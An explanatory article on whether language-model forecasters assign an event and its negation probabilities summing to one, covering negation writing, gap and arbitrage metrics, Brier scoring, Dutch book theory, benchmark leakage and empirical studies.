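# Do language models give an event and its negation probabilities that sum to one?

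## Forecasting questions, their negations and how forecasts are scored

A binary forecasting question asks whether a specified event will happen by a specified date. A forecaster answers with a probability. The event either happens or does not, so the two probabilities must add to one, and a forecaster who gives the event 70% should give its negation 30%. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now forecast elections, wars, prices and sports results. When researchers ask the same model a question and its negation in separate conversations, the two answers often do not add to one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to Trump's election as US president and 0.7 to the election of someone other than Trump.

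In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best of these systems roughly level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). But forecasting systems typically handle each question on its own, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, and nothing then forces the answer to one question to agree with the answer to another. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%", which may well be true of a model that can see the probabilities of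 both an event and its negation.

### What a question contains

Paleka and colleagues give each question a title, a body with the resolution criteria, and a resolution date. One of their machine-written examples has the title "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?" Under the criteria in its body, astronauts must land on the lunar surface and return safely, and Roscosmos (the Russian space agency) or a comparable authority must recognise the mission. A joint mission counts if Russians are in the landing crew. The question resolves NO if no mission meets these criteria. It also resolves NO if the public record is unclear at the deadline, unless an official body confirms the success.

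The resolution criteria in a question's body take priority over its title. A crew that launches, circles the Moon and comes home satisfies the title as most people would read it, but the question still resolves NO. Yuan and colleagues state in their prompt that the criteria override the question text when the two conflict.

### How a model gives a probability

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Paleka and colleagues tell the model that it is a well-calibrated forecaster and request a figure between 0 and 1 for the question resolving YES, with nothing else in the reply. In a second version the model first reasons in writing, and another model extracts the number from the result. (The second prompt contains a slip. It tells the model to give a small probability if a NO resolution is unlikely, which is backwards. Capable models probably read past it, but it is an awkward slip in an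 experiment about telling YES from NO.)

Another method skips the stated number. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore instruct the model to answer "yes" or "no" and read off how much probability each word receives:

probability of the event = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

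If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.63 and "no" a probability of 0.27, the forecast is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. This calculation ignores the probability the model gives to other tokens, which is usually negligible. Yuan and colleagues take forecasts this way from a small open model that they trained. They could not do this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 because the method needs access to the token probabilities.

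Their system uses GPT-5.1 differently, as an agent that searches the web for news before it answers. It receives the question, the criteria, the forecast date and the resolution date, and returns a stated probability with a short explanation, one to five reasons for YES, one to five for NO, and the main uncertainties. Searching adds a source of disagreement that the simpler set-ups lack, because the search for a question and the search for its negation may turn up different articles.

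### Writing a true negation

A complement pair consists of a question P and its negation, not-P, written so that exactly one of them resolves YES. For the Moon question, the negation's title is easy to write: "Will Russia fail to launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?" The body is harder, because the negation must resolve NO whenever the original resolves YES, and YES in every other case. Those other cases include a mission that launches but does not land, and unclear cases, which also resolve NO in the original.

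If the writer reverses the main condition but leaves the last clause unchanged, so that unclear cases resolve NO in both versions, the two questions are no longer complements. A forecaster who thinks a clear success is 2% likely, a clear failure 97% and an unclear outcome 1% should answer 0.02 and 0.97, which correctly sum to 0.99 rather than 1.

The probabilities of everyday opposites also fail to add to one, often by a larger margin. "Will the home team win?" and "Will the home team lose?" both resolve NO after a draw. If the chances are 45% for a win, 25% for a draw and 30% for a loss, the correct answers to the two questions add to 0.75. The negation of "win" is "fail to win", which covers both a draw and a loss.

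Correct forecasts can also add to more than one, when a question and its negation overlap so that both could resolve YES. For example, Paleka and colleagues collected a question from the forecasting platform Metaculus whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but whose body accepts a landing up to December 31, 2030. If the negation were written from the title alone, with its deadline at the start of 2030, a landing in June 2030 would resolve both questions YES.

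Studies of this subject need hundreds of pairs, and language models write most of them. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the negations and used another model call to reject any whose criteria did not reverse the original's. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the negations and a second model judge them. The judge approved 1,580 of 1,581, but this high approval rate is weak evidence of quality because the judge may be lenient. The researchers then read 50 of the approved cases and found no faults, which is stronger evidence. That result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault rate of up to 5.82%, the value of p at which (1 − p)^50 equals 0.05. Faulty negations are therefore unlikely to be common in that data, though there could be a few dozen.

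### The gap

For a complement pair, the gap g is the forecast for P plus the forecast for not-P, minus 1. Take a model that gives 0.70 to P and, in a fresh conversation, 0.50 to not-P:

g = 0.70 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.20

The gap is positive when the two forecasts add to more than one and negative when they add to less. It can also be read as the difference between two forecasts for P, one given directly and one implied by the forecast for not-P. Here the direct forecast is 0.70 and the implied one is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

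The fresh conversation (separate-session elicitation) is essential to the measurement. A model that can see its earlier 0.70 need only subtract.

Gaps of +0.20 and −0.20 average to zero, so a plain average over many pairs can make an erratic forecaster look consistent. To measure the size of the mismatch, researchers square each gap before averaging, which gives the negation squared error. The example pair has a squared gap of 0.04. The signed average still shows whether gaps tend to be positive or negative. Part of any single gap is noise, because a model may give the same question 0.48 on one run and 0.50 on the next. Averaging many runs of each question removes most of this noise and leaves the persistent gap. Other measures include the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against both forecasts.

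### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The scores for the example pair are as follows.

| Question | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
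| not-P | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the two | | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is smallest when f equals p. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the unsquared distance lacks this property. Someone who believes 0.70 expects a distance of 0.42 from stating 0.70 but only 0.30 from stating 1, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

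The same authors propose a rescaled version, the Brier Index, equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters' Brier score at the time, 0.086, becomes about 70.7%. Although the index is a percentage, it is not the share of questions a forecaster got right.

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration differs from accuracy, and both differ from coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution matches all of them. Among other things, this requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one.

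A forecaster that gives 50% to every question shows that consistency on negations, calibration and accuracy are different properties. Its gap is zero on every complement pair. It is also perfectly calibrated on any collection of complete pairs, because exactly half of those questions resolve YES. Yet its forecasts carry no information about the outcomes, and its Brier score is always 0.25. Paleka and colleagues mention this forecaster as an easy way to pass their negation check. It is not fully coherent, because it gives 50% each to a win, a draw and a loss in the same match, for a total of 150%.

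If a forecaster gives 0.90 to an event that happens and 0.30 to its negation, the gap is 0.20, as in the earlier example, but the scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. This forecaster is far more accurate than the one whose probabilities always sum to one, even though it violates additivity.

Calibration limits the average gap. If a forecaster is exactly calibrated over a collection of complete pairs, its forecasts add up to the number of questions that resolve YES, which is one per pair, so the mean gap is zero. Individual gaps can still be large. Suppose the forecaster gives 1 to an event that happens and 0.5 to its negation, then 0 to an event that does not happen and 0.5 to that negation. It is perfectly calibrated, because the event at 1 occurred, the event at 0 did not, and one of the two questions at 0.5 resolved YES. Yet the gaps are +0.5 and −0.5.

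### ForecastBench and the problem of leaked outcomes

Much of the recent evidence uses questions from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the answers become known. Its market questions come from the prediction markets and forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on the same events or estimate their probabilities. Its dataset questions are templates filled in from regularly updated sources such as FRED, a database of economic statistics, and ACLED, which tracks political violence and protest.

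*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the benchmark as it was in late 2025, when each round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. One market question is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" One dataset question is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the previous 360 days. Each market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question takes up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

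The organisers average the scores for market questions and dataset questions separately and give the two averages equal weight. Yuan and colleagues do the same for both gaps and accuracy. Their test set has 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, so each market question counts about five and a half times as much as each dataset question. The public leaderboard also adjusts scores for question difficulty, because forecasters don't all answer the same questions. A study's raw Brier score is therefore not directly comparable with a leaderboard score.

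Some entrants receive the market's forecast in the prompt, and models rely on it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it received, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that the organisers' baseline models scored a median of 51.5 on the Brier Index for market questions without the market's forecast and 68.1 with it. Submitting that forecast unchanged would have scored 70.93. A visible forecast is a problem for studies of complement pairs, because a model can copy it for P and subtract it from one for not-P, and so appear both accurate and additive. Yuan and colleagues block prediction-market sites from their agent's searches.

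A model that remembers how an election ended can give 0.99 to what happened and 0.01 to its negation without any skill at forecasting. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways that answers leak into tests on past events: the model's search may retrieve reports written after the event, and newer models train on data that already contain the result. Karger and colleagues add that the stated end date of a model's training data is often an estimate, and that later rounds of training can bring in more recent facts. They therefore ask only about events that have not happened yet.

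Yuan and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, so they had to keep the answers out of the models' training data and search results. Their test questions date from May 10 to July 5, 2026, after the release of the open model they trained and after the end of GPT-5.1's training data. Their search tool returned only pages dated before each question's release. The choice of question dates is an almost fully reliable safeguard, but the search filter depends on websites dating their pages correctly.

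ForecastBench includes only one direction of each of these questions, so Yuan and colleagues had to add the negations. The resolution of P also determines that of not-P, so the negations did not need to be resolved separately. Measuring how far the two probabilities are from summing to one requires no outcome at all, so Paleka and colleagues could build 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028 and run them on GPT-4o in 2024.

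## What theory proves about forecasts that do not sum to one

If a model's forecasts for an event and its negation do not sum to one, a bettor trading at those probabilities could make a certain profit, and some other pair of forecasts would earn a better total score whether or not the event happens. Neither result shows which of the two forecasts is wrong or guarantees a better answer to the one question a user asked.

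### The sure profit

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in the 1920s, and to Bruno de Finetti, who published a theorem on it in 1937. In this argument, a forecaster's probability for an event is the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event 0.70 should be as willing to buy the ticket for $0.70 as to sell it for that amount. A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at the forecaster's fair prices, that together lose the forecaster money in every possible outcome.

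In the earlier pair, the forecast for P was p = 0.70 and the forecast for not-P was q = 0.50. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on P for $0.70 and a ticket on not-P for $0.50, collecting $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps $0.20. If the forecasts had summed to 0.80, the bettor would have bought both tickets for $0.80 and collected $1. In either case, the profit on a pair of $1 tickets is |g|, the size of the gap.

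Larger tickets would bring a larger profit, so a useful measure has to limit the bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the bettor's total stake to one unit, where a ticket's stake is the amount it pays. Two $1 tickets use two units, so the profit per unit is |g|/2, or 0.10 in the example.

No uneven split of the stakes does better. Let the bettor buy a tickets on P and b tickets on not-P, with a negative number for a sale. The profits are:

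if P happens: a(1 − p) − bq

if P does not happen: b(1 − q) − ap

Let m = (p + 1 − q)/2, the midpoint between the direct forecast for P and the implied one. The average of the two profits, with weight m on the first and 1 − m on the second, is −(a + b)g/2, which cannot exceed |g|/2 when the stakes total at most one unit. The smaller profit is never above this average, so no bettor can guarantee more than |g|/2.

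Andrews and Sarkar prove a general version for any finite set of events. The largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of stake equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single forecast (the sup norm). In the example pair, the two forecasts must fall by a total of 0.20, so at least one must fall by 0.10 or more. Lowering both by 0.10, to 0.60 and 0.40, gives the minimum distance of 0.10.

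The argument also requires that coherent probabilities avoid sure losses. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that if people who obey the laws of probability were also open to sure losses, the losses would give nobody a reason to obey those laws. For an event and its negation, the formula rules this out, since a gap of zero gives a guaranteed profit of zero. De Finetti's theorem covers the general case by showing that a finite set of probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if it is coherent. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's answers pass this test, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

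A forecaster can pass consistency checks on every possible set of events and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### A market that moves its prices

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite in a different way, by letting the prices respond to trades. They treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, a dealer whose price for an event rises as people buy and falls as they sell. A trader who moves the price from p to r earns ln r − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. (Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the amounts are in dollars for a market with a $1 subsidy.)

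Suppose a trader moves the price of P from p to r and the price of not-P from q to 1 − r, so that the new prices sum to one. The total profit is:

if P happens: 2 ln r − ln p − ln(1 − q)

if P does not happen: 2 ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) − ln q

A higher r raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

r / (1 − r) = √( p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) )

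and therefore

r = √(p(1 − q)) / ( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Putting this r back into either profit gives the arbitrage metric for a complement pair:

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The price r is also a repaired forecast for P, and Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that returns such repaired forecasts in place of the originals. The odds of r (the probability of the event divided by the probability that it fails) are the geometric mean of the odds of the direct forecast and the implied forecast, 1 − q. The same formulas apply to two paraphrases of one question, with the second answer in place of 1 − q, so a negation check is mathematically a comparison of two answers to the same question.

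| Forecasts for P and not-P | Gap | Sure profit per unit staked | V | Midpoint m | Logarithmic repair r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 and 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 0.604 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.940 | 0.966 |

The last two pairs have gaps of the same size, so the betting measure with fixed prices gives them the same score. V is more than five times as large for the third pair as for the second, because the third pair's forecasts are much further apart in odds. In the second pair, the direct forecast is 0.50 and the implied one 0.40, or odds of 1 and 0.67, which differ by a factor of 1.5. In the third pair, the forecasts for P are 0.89 and 0.99, or odds of about 8 and 99, which differ by a factor of 12. Paleka and colleagues consider equal treatment of the two pairs counter-intuitive in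 many applications. It does seem wrong for rare disasters, where whether anyone prepares may depend on the difference between 1% and 11%. The fixed-price measure is arguably fine for a user who only wants to know whether an event is likely.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, derive an approximation for small gaps that shows how this sensitivity grows. In terms of the midpoint m, it is

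V ≈ g² / (4m(1 − m))

When m is 0.50, V is about equal to the squared gap. When m is 0.97, the same gap gives a V more than eight times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failing when V reaches 0.01. A pair therefore fails at a gap of about 0.10 when m is 0.50, but at a gap of only about 0.03 when m is 0.97, so the share of pairs that fail depends partly on how extreme the forecasts are.

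The logarithm also gives great weight to forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. If p is 1, the repaired forecast for P is 1 whether q is 0.50 or 0.90, so a single answer of 100% determines the repaired forecast. If the model gives 100% to both the event and its negation, V is infinite.

Paleka and colleagues report a second measure, the frequentist metric, which is statistical rather than financial. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world many times and answers with the share of simulations in which the event occurs. Random sampling would make this forecaster slightly inconsistent. The metric is the number of standard deviations between a model's answers and those the forecaster would give, rescaled so that it does not depend on the number of simulations. They again use the pair 0.50 and 0.60 to set the failure threshold.

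### A better pair of forecasts in every outcome

Scoring rules lead to a similar conclusion without any bets. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a theorem about forecasts for any finite list of events. It assumes a proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous one that, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for stating exactly what they believe. The total score is the sum of the scores for the separate events. The theorem has two parts:

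- If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set gets a strictly better total in every possible outcome.
- If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

Predd and colleagues credit de Finetti's 1974 book, which used squared error, with starting this line of work. They cite a 1998 paper by the philosopher James Joyce for an analysis of it. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), obtains similar results under conditions much weaker than requiring the total score to be a simple sum.

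For a complement pair and squared error, the proof follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Plot the two forecasts as a point (p, q) in a square. Perfect forecasts would be (1, 0) if P happens and (0, 1) if it does not, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two corners. The nearest point on that line to (p, q) is (p − g/2, q − g/2), where P's probability is the midpoint m. The step to that point meets the line at a right angle, so the squared distance from (p, q) to either corner equals the squared distance from the new point to that corner plus the squared length of the step, g²/2. The squared distance to the correct corner is the total score, so moving to the new point lowers the score by g²/2 whether or not P happens.

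In the example, the forecasts move from (0.70, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40), and the total falls by 0.02 in both outcomes.

| Outcome | Question | Score at 0.70 and 0.50 | Score at 0.60 and 0.40 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P happens | P | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| | not-P | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| | Total | 0.34 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| P does not happen | P | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| | not-P | 0.25 | 0.36 | +0.11 |
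| | Total | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

If P happens, the repair has made the forecast for P worse. The theorem still holds because it concerns the total score, and the improvement on not-P outweighs the loss on P. But a user who asked only about P doesn't benefit from a better forecast for not-P, a question the researcher added. For that user, the repair improves the expected score if the true probability of P is below 0.65, and therefore closer to the repaired forecast of 0.60 than to the original. It worsens the expected score if the true probability is above 0.65.

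Yuan and colleagues make the same point with a different kind of incoherence. In their example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 that the candidate wins by at least 5%. These forecasts are incoherent because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right.

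The result also depends on the scoring rule being proper. Under absolute distance, which is improper, the pair (0.70, 0.50) has a total distance of 0.80 if P happens and 1.20 if it does not. The pair (0.60, 0.40) has the same two totals, and no coherent pair has a lower total in both outcomes.

The size of the guaranteed improvement depends on the scoring rule. Hess and Levine use Predd and colleagues' work to show that it is at least the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where the scoring rule defines distance. For a complement pair under squared error, this distance is g²/2. Under the logarithmic score it is V, because the trader's profit in Paleka and colleagues' market is exactly the improvement in the pair's total logarithmic score. The two rules also repair the pair differently. If the event is given 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the event's repaired probability is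 0.940 under squared error and 0.966 under the logarithmic score. Choosing between the repairs amounts to choosing how heavily to penalize confident mistakes.

### When averaging beats the direct answer

The midpoint m is the plain average of the direct and implied forecasts for P. Its score on P follows from an identity that holds question by question. Let y be 1 if P happens and 0 if it does not, and write u = p − y and v = (1 − q) − y for the two errors. The error of the average is (u + v)/2, and

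((u + v)/2)² = (u² + v²)/2 − (u − v)²/4

Since u − v = p + q − 1 = g, the Brier score of the average equals the mean of the two Brier scores minus g²/4. The implied forecast scores the same on P as q does on not-P, because reversing both the forecast and the outcome doesn't change the size of the error. In the example, if P happens, the mean score is 0.17 and g²/4 is 0.01, so the average scores 0.16.

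Averaging is therefore always better than picking one of the two forecasts by tossing a coin, unless the gap is zero. It does not always beat the direct forecast. Rearranging the identity gives the condition:

Brier score of the implied forecast − Brier score of the direct forecast < g²/2

The same condition holds over many questions, with each term replaced by its mean. If the direct and implied forecasts are equally accurate overall, averaging them lowers the Brier score by a quarter of the negation squared error. Averaging also helps if the implied forecasts are somewhat worse. Yuan and colleagues measured a negation squared error of 0.0468 for their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which had a Brier score of about 0.152 on the original questions. Averaging would have improved on its direct forecasts as long as the implied forecasts' Brier score was less than about 0.023 higher.

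That is a fairly generous allowance, though a model that handles negated questions badly could exceed it. The remedy would then be to give the direct forecast more weight. With weight w on the direct forecast and 1 − w on the implied one, the combined score is the weighted mean of the two scores minus w(1 − w)g². Choosing w well requires resolved questions, because the gap does not show which forecast is more reliable.

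### Errors that leave no gap

A simple model of the errors shows what a complement pair can and cannot detect. Let t be the probability that a well-informed forecaster would give to P. Suppose the language model departs from t in three ways. It adds a constant lean, L, towards YES on every question. It hedges by moving a fraction h of the way towards 50%. And it makes some further error on each question, e₁ on P and e₂ on not-P. As long as no forecast runs into 0 or 1, the forecasts are

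p = t + L + h(0.5 − t) + e₁

q = (1 − t) + L + h(t − 0.5) + e₂

Adding them and subtracting 1 gives the gap, and averaging p with 1 − q gives the midpoint:

g = 2L + e₁ + e₂

m = t + h(0.5 − t) + (e₁ − e₂)/2

The gap contains twice the lean, and the midpoint contains none of it, so averaging removes the lean completely. Hedging lowers the forecast for a likely event by as much as it raises the forecast for the unlikely negation, so the gap stays at zero and the average is as hedged as the original forecast. The same holds for overconfidence, which corresponds to a negative h.

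The table applies this to an event with t = 0.70.

| Error | Forecast for P | Forecast for not-P | Gap | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Lean of 0.10 towards YES | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Hedging halfway to 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mistaken view of the event | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Error of +0.20 on P only | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
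| Error of +0.20 on not-P only | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |

The most important error that a sum-to-one check misses is probably a mistaken view of the event. A model that has missed an important news story will misjudge P and not-P by equal and opposite amounts (e₂ = −e₁), so its two forecasts will still sum to one. The same happens when a system retrieves the same misleading article for both questions. A small gap between the sum and one is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, even when the model is neither hedging nor answering 50% to everything.

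Three rows have a gap of 0.20. Averaging removes the error when it comes from a lean, halves it when it is only on P, and makes the forecast for P worse when the error is only on not-P. We cannot distinguish these cases from the gap alone. The signed average gap over many pairs helps a little, because a constant lean towards YES makes it positive. If e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors of equal variance, averaging halves that variance, but asking the original question twice and averaging the answers would do the same. Unlike asking twice, using the negated question also removes the lean, if real models have one.

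Errors can also offset one another in the direct answer. A model might have a lean of 0.10 and hedge by moving its forecasts a quarter of the way to 50%. For an event with t = 0.90, hedging lowers the forecast for P by 0.10 and the lean raises it by 0.10, so the direct answer is 0.90, which is correct. The forecast for not-P is 0.30, so averaging lowers the answer to 0.80. For an event with t = 0.10, both errors raise the forecast for P. The direct answer is 0.30, and averaging improves it to 0.20. The benefit of averaging for a model with both faults therefore depends on how many of the questions concern unlikely events.

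### Objections to the betting argument

Most philosophers who discuss Dutch books accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a sure loss shows that anything is wrong with a person's beliefs. Some of their objections apply to language models better than others do.

One objection is that betting prices can differ from beliefs. Hájek mentions bets on claims that nobody can verify, and bets with side effects, such as annoying a spouse who hates gambling. A language model that states probabilities has no money and places no bets, so the argument might seem not to apply to it. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this difficulty by treating the profit as a measure of disagreement among the stated numbers. They say these numbers may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. This seems the right way to use the theorem for language models, but it does not explain why the disagreement matters.

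A related objection is that the loss is only hypothetical, because the forecaster can refuse to bet or may never meet a bettor who would exploit the gap. Hájek compares the argument to advising people to avoid Venice because they could die painfully there. The same forecaster could even make a sure gain if a bettor took the other side of both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and avoids the problem by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones.

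The usual reply to these objections is that the bettor is only a dramatic device, and that the real fault of an incoherent person is valuing the same thing in two ways. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend this reading and trace it to Ramsey. The fault is unusually clear for a complement pair. A forecaster who gives P 0.70 and not-P 0.50 regards $0.50 as a fair price for selling a ticket on not-P. That sale gains $0.50 if P happens and loses $0.50 if it does not, exactly like buying a ticket on P for $0.50. But the forecaster also regards $0.70 as a fair price for the ticket on P, so the two valuations conflict even if nobody places a bet.

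This version also avoids much of the trouble with the package principle, the assumption that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and might reasonably accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Schwarz adds that a person who cares about the net result of all their transactions has no obvious reason to make the last trade that completes a Dutch book. The sure loss on a complement pair requires both bets, while the conflict of valuations requires only comparing two ways of making one bet. It still assumes that the forecaster values money the same way in both.

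In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), David Christensen objects that the Dutch book argument is meant to be about beliefs but finds a fault in preferences, which do not clearly belong to the study of knowledge. His own 1996 version assumes a weaker connection, in which beliefs do not cause anyone to bet but "sanction" some bets as fair, and beliefs that sanction a sure loss are defective. Critics reply that a judgement of fairness still depends on what a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs and valuations connect, the argument does establish a defect in how an incoherent person evaluates options, but that a general charge of irrationality needs a further argument.

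This dispute largely does not affect the accuracy theorem, because the theorem does not involve money or preferences. The theorem does assume that scores on different questions should be added together, which resembles the package principle. A benchmark that scores both members of each pair meets this assumption by design, but a person who asks a single question does not.

A final difficulty arises only with separate sessions, which may see different evidence. Hájek reports an argument of Christensen's that a husband and wife may disagree without either being irrational, even though a bettor could make a guaranteed profit by trading with both. (Christensen used it against Dutch books that compare one person's beliefs at different times.) Similarly, two sessions of a model whose searches found different articles may each have responded sensibly to what they read. Andrews recommends testing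 coherence only among answers given in the same role, such as that of a weather forecaster, since it is unclear why answers from different roles should agree. But sessions in the same role may still have different evidence, so a gap between two search-based forecasts is weaker grounds for calling the model irrational than a gap between two answers based on the same information. The accuracy theorem applies in either case, because its proof uses only the two numbers. Replacing 0.70 and 0.50 with 0.60 and 0.40 improves their total score even if they came from two different people.

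## Studies that ask both versions of real forecasting questions

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have written negations of real forecasting questions and asked language models both versions. All of them found models whose two forecasts did not sum to one. The typical gap between the sum and one was about 10 to 30 percentage points in the two studies that allow an estimate. Random variation between runs may explain much of this gap, at least in the one system whose forecasts researchers repeated and averaged.

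### The first tests

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing whether a model's answers agree with one another when nobody can yet tell whether they are right. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions, and both models failed simple checks, including negation. Another check used quantities that can only move in one direction, such as sports records, and the forecasts sometimes moved back and forth over the years.

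A single sentence has no room for detailed resolution criteria, so a model could reasonably read a question and its negation as about slightly different events. The study also used a different measure of inconsistency for each check, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The negation measure was proportional to the gap, which is easy to interpret, but scores on different checks were not comparable.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, used questions from GleanGen, a prediction market in which more than 2,000 Google employees trade a virtual currency. They dropped questions about Google itself, which an outside model could not be expected to answer. They had PaLM 2, a Google model whose main training ended in July 2022, make the forecasts. The prompt gave the event's name, the condition for it to count as true, the deadline, and the number of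 days from August 1, 2022 to the deadline. Of the 351 events in their main set, 78 were open on August 1, 2022.

Yuan and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that early models gave inconsistent forecasts, such as probabilities for an event and its negation that did not sum to one. Pratt and colleagues found that models tended to call most events unlikely. This tendency looks like skill on a prediction market, where most events do not happen. To correct for it, they also scored the events that happened separately from those that did not, and averaged the two scores.

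A model may give events low probabilities for either of two reasons, which complement pairs can distinguish. If it predicts that the status quo will continue, it will give the event a low probability and its negation a high one, and the gap can be zero. If it leans towards NO whatever the question, the gap will be negative.

### Eight models on questions from 2024

Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested far more models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The last two are early OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Negation was one of the study's ten consistency checks.

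The questions came from three sources. The researchers collected over 500 from Metaculus and Manifold, all scheduled to resolve between May 1 and August 15, 2024. GPT-4o checked whether each title matched its body and whether the criteria were precise, and 242 passed.

A second set came from news articles. The researchers got 221 usable questions from 1,019 articles from July and August 2024. News articles mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them mostly resolve YES. To balance the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o swap the companies, places or products in the questions. A question about Tesla upgrading the software of 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about Ford in the United States, and a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane. This produced 4,763 questions, and a model with search access could confirm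 the answers to 2,621 of them.

The third set has 900 machine-written questions that resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

GPT-4o wrote and checked the negations, each with its own resolution criteria. Showing the original question with an instruction to forecast the opposite would have been simpler, but Paleka and colleagues rejected this kind of format for their logically derived questions because an unnatural format might itself change how models answer. They also say that writing criteria to match a derived event is not straightforward and that only the newest models of the time could do it. They report an error rate of under 5% for the answers to the news questions but do not report one for the negations, so some of the failures below may come from faulty question pairs.

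Most models received 200 pairs from the forecasting platforms and 300 from the news set. A pair fails if its arbitrage metric V is at least 0.01, which is about the value when a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. The researchers acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold, and they describe this one as equivalent to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

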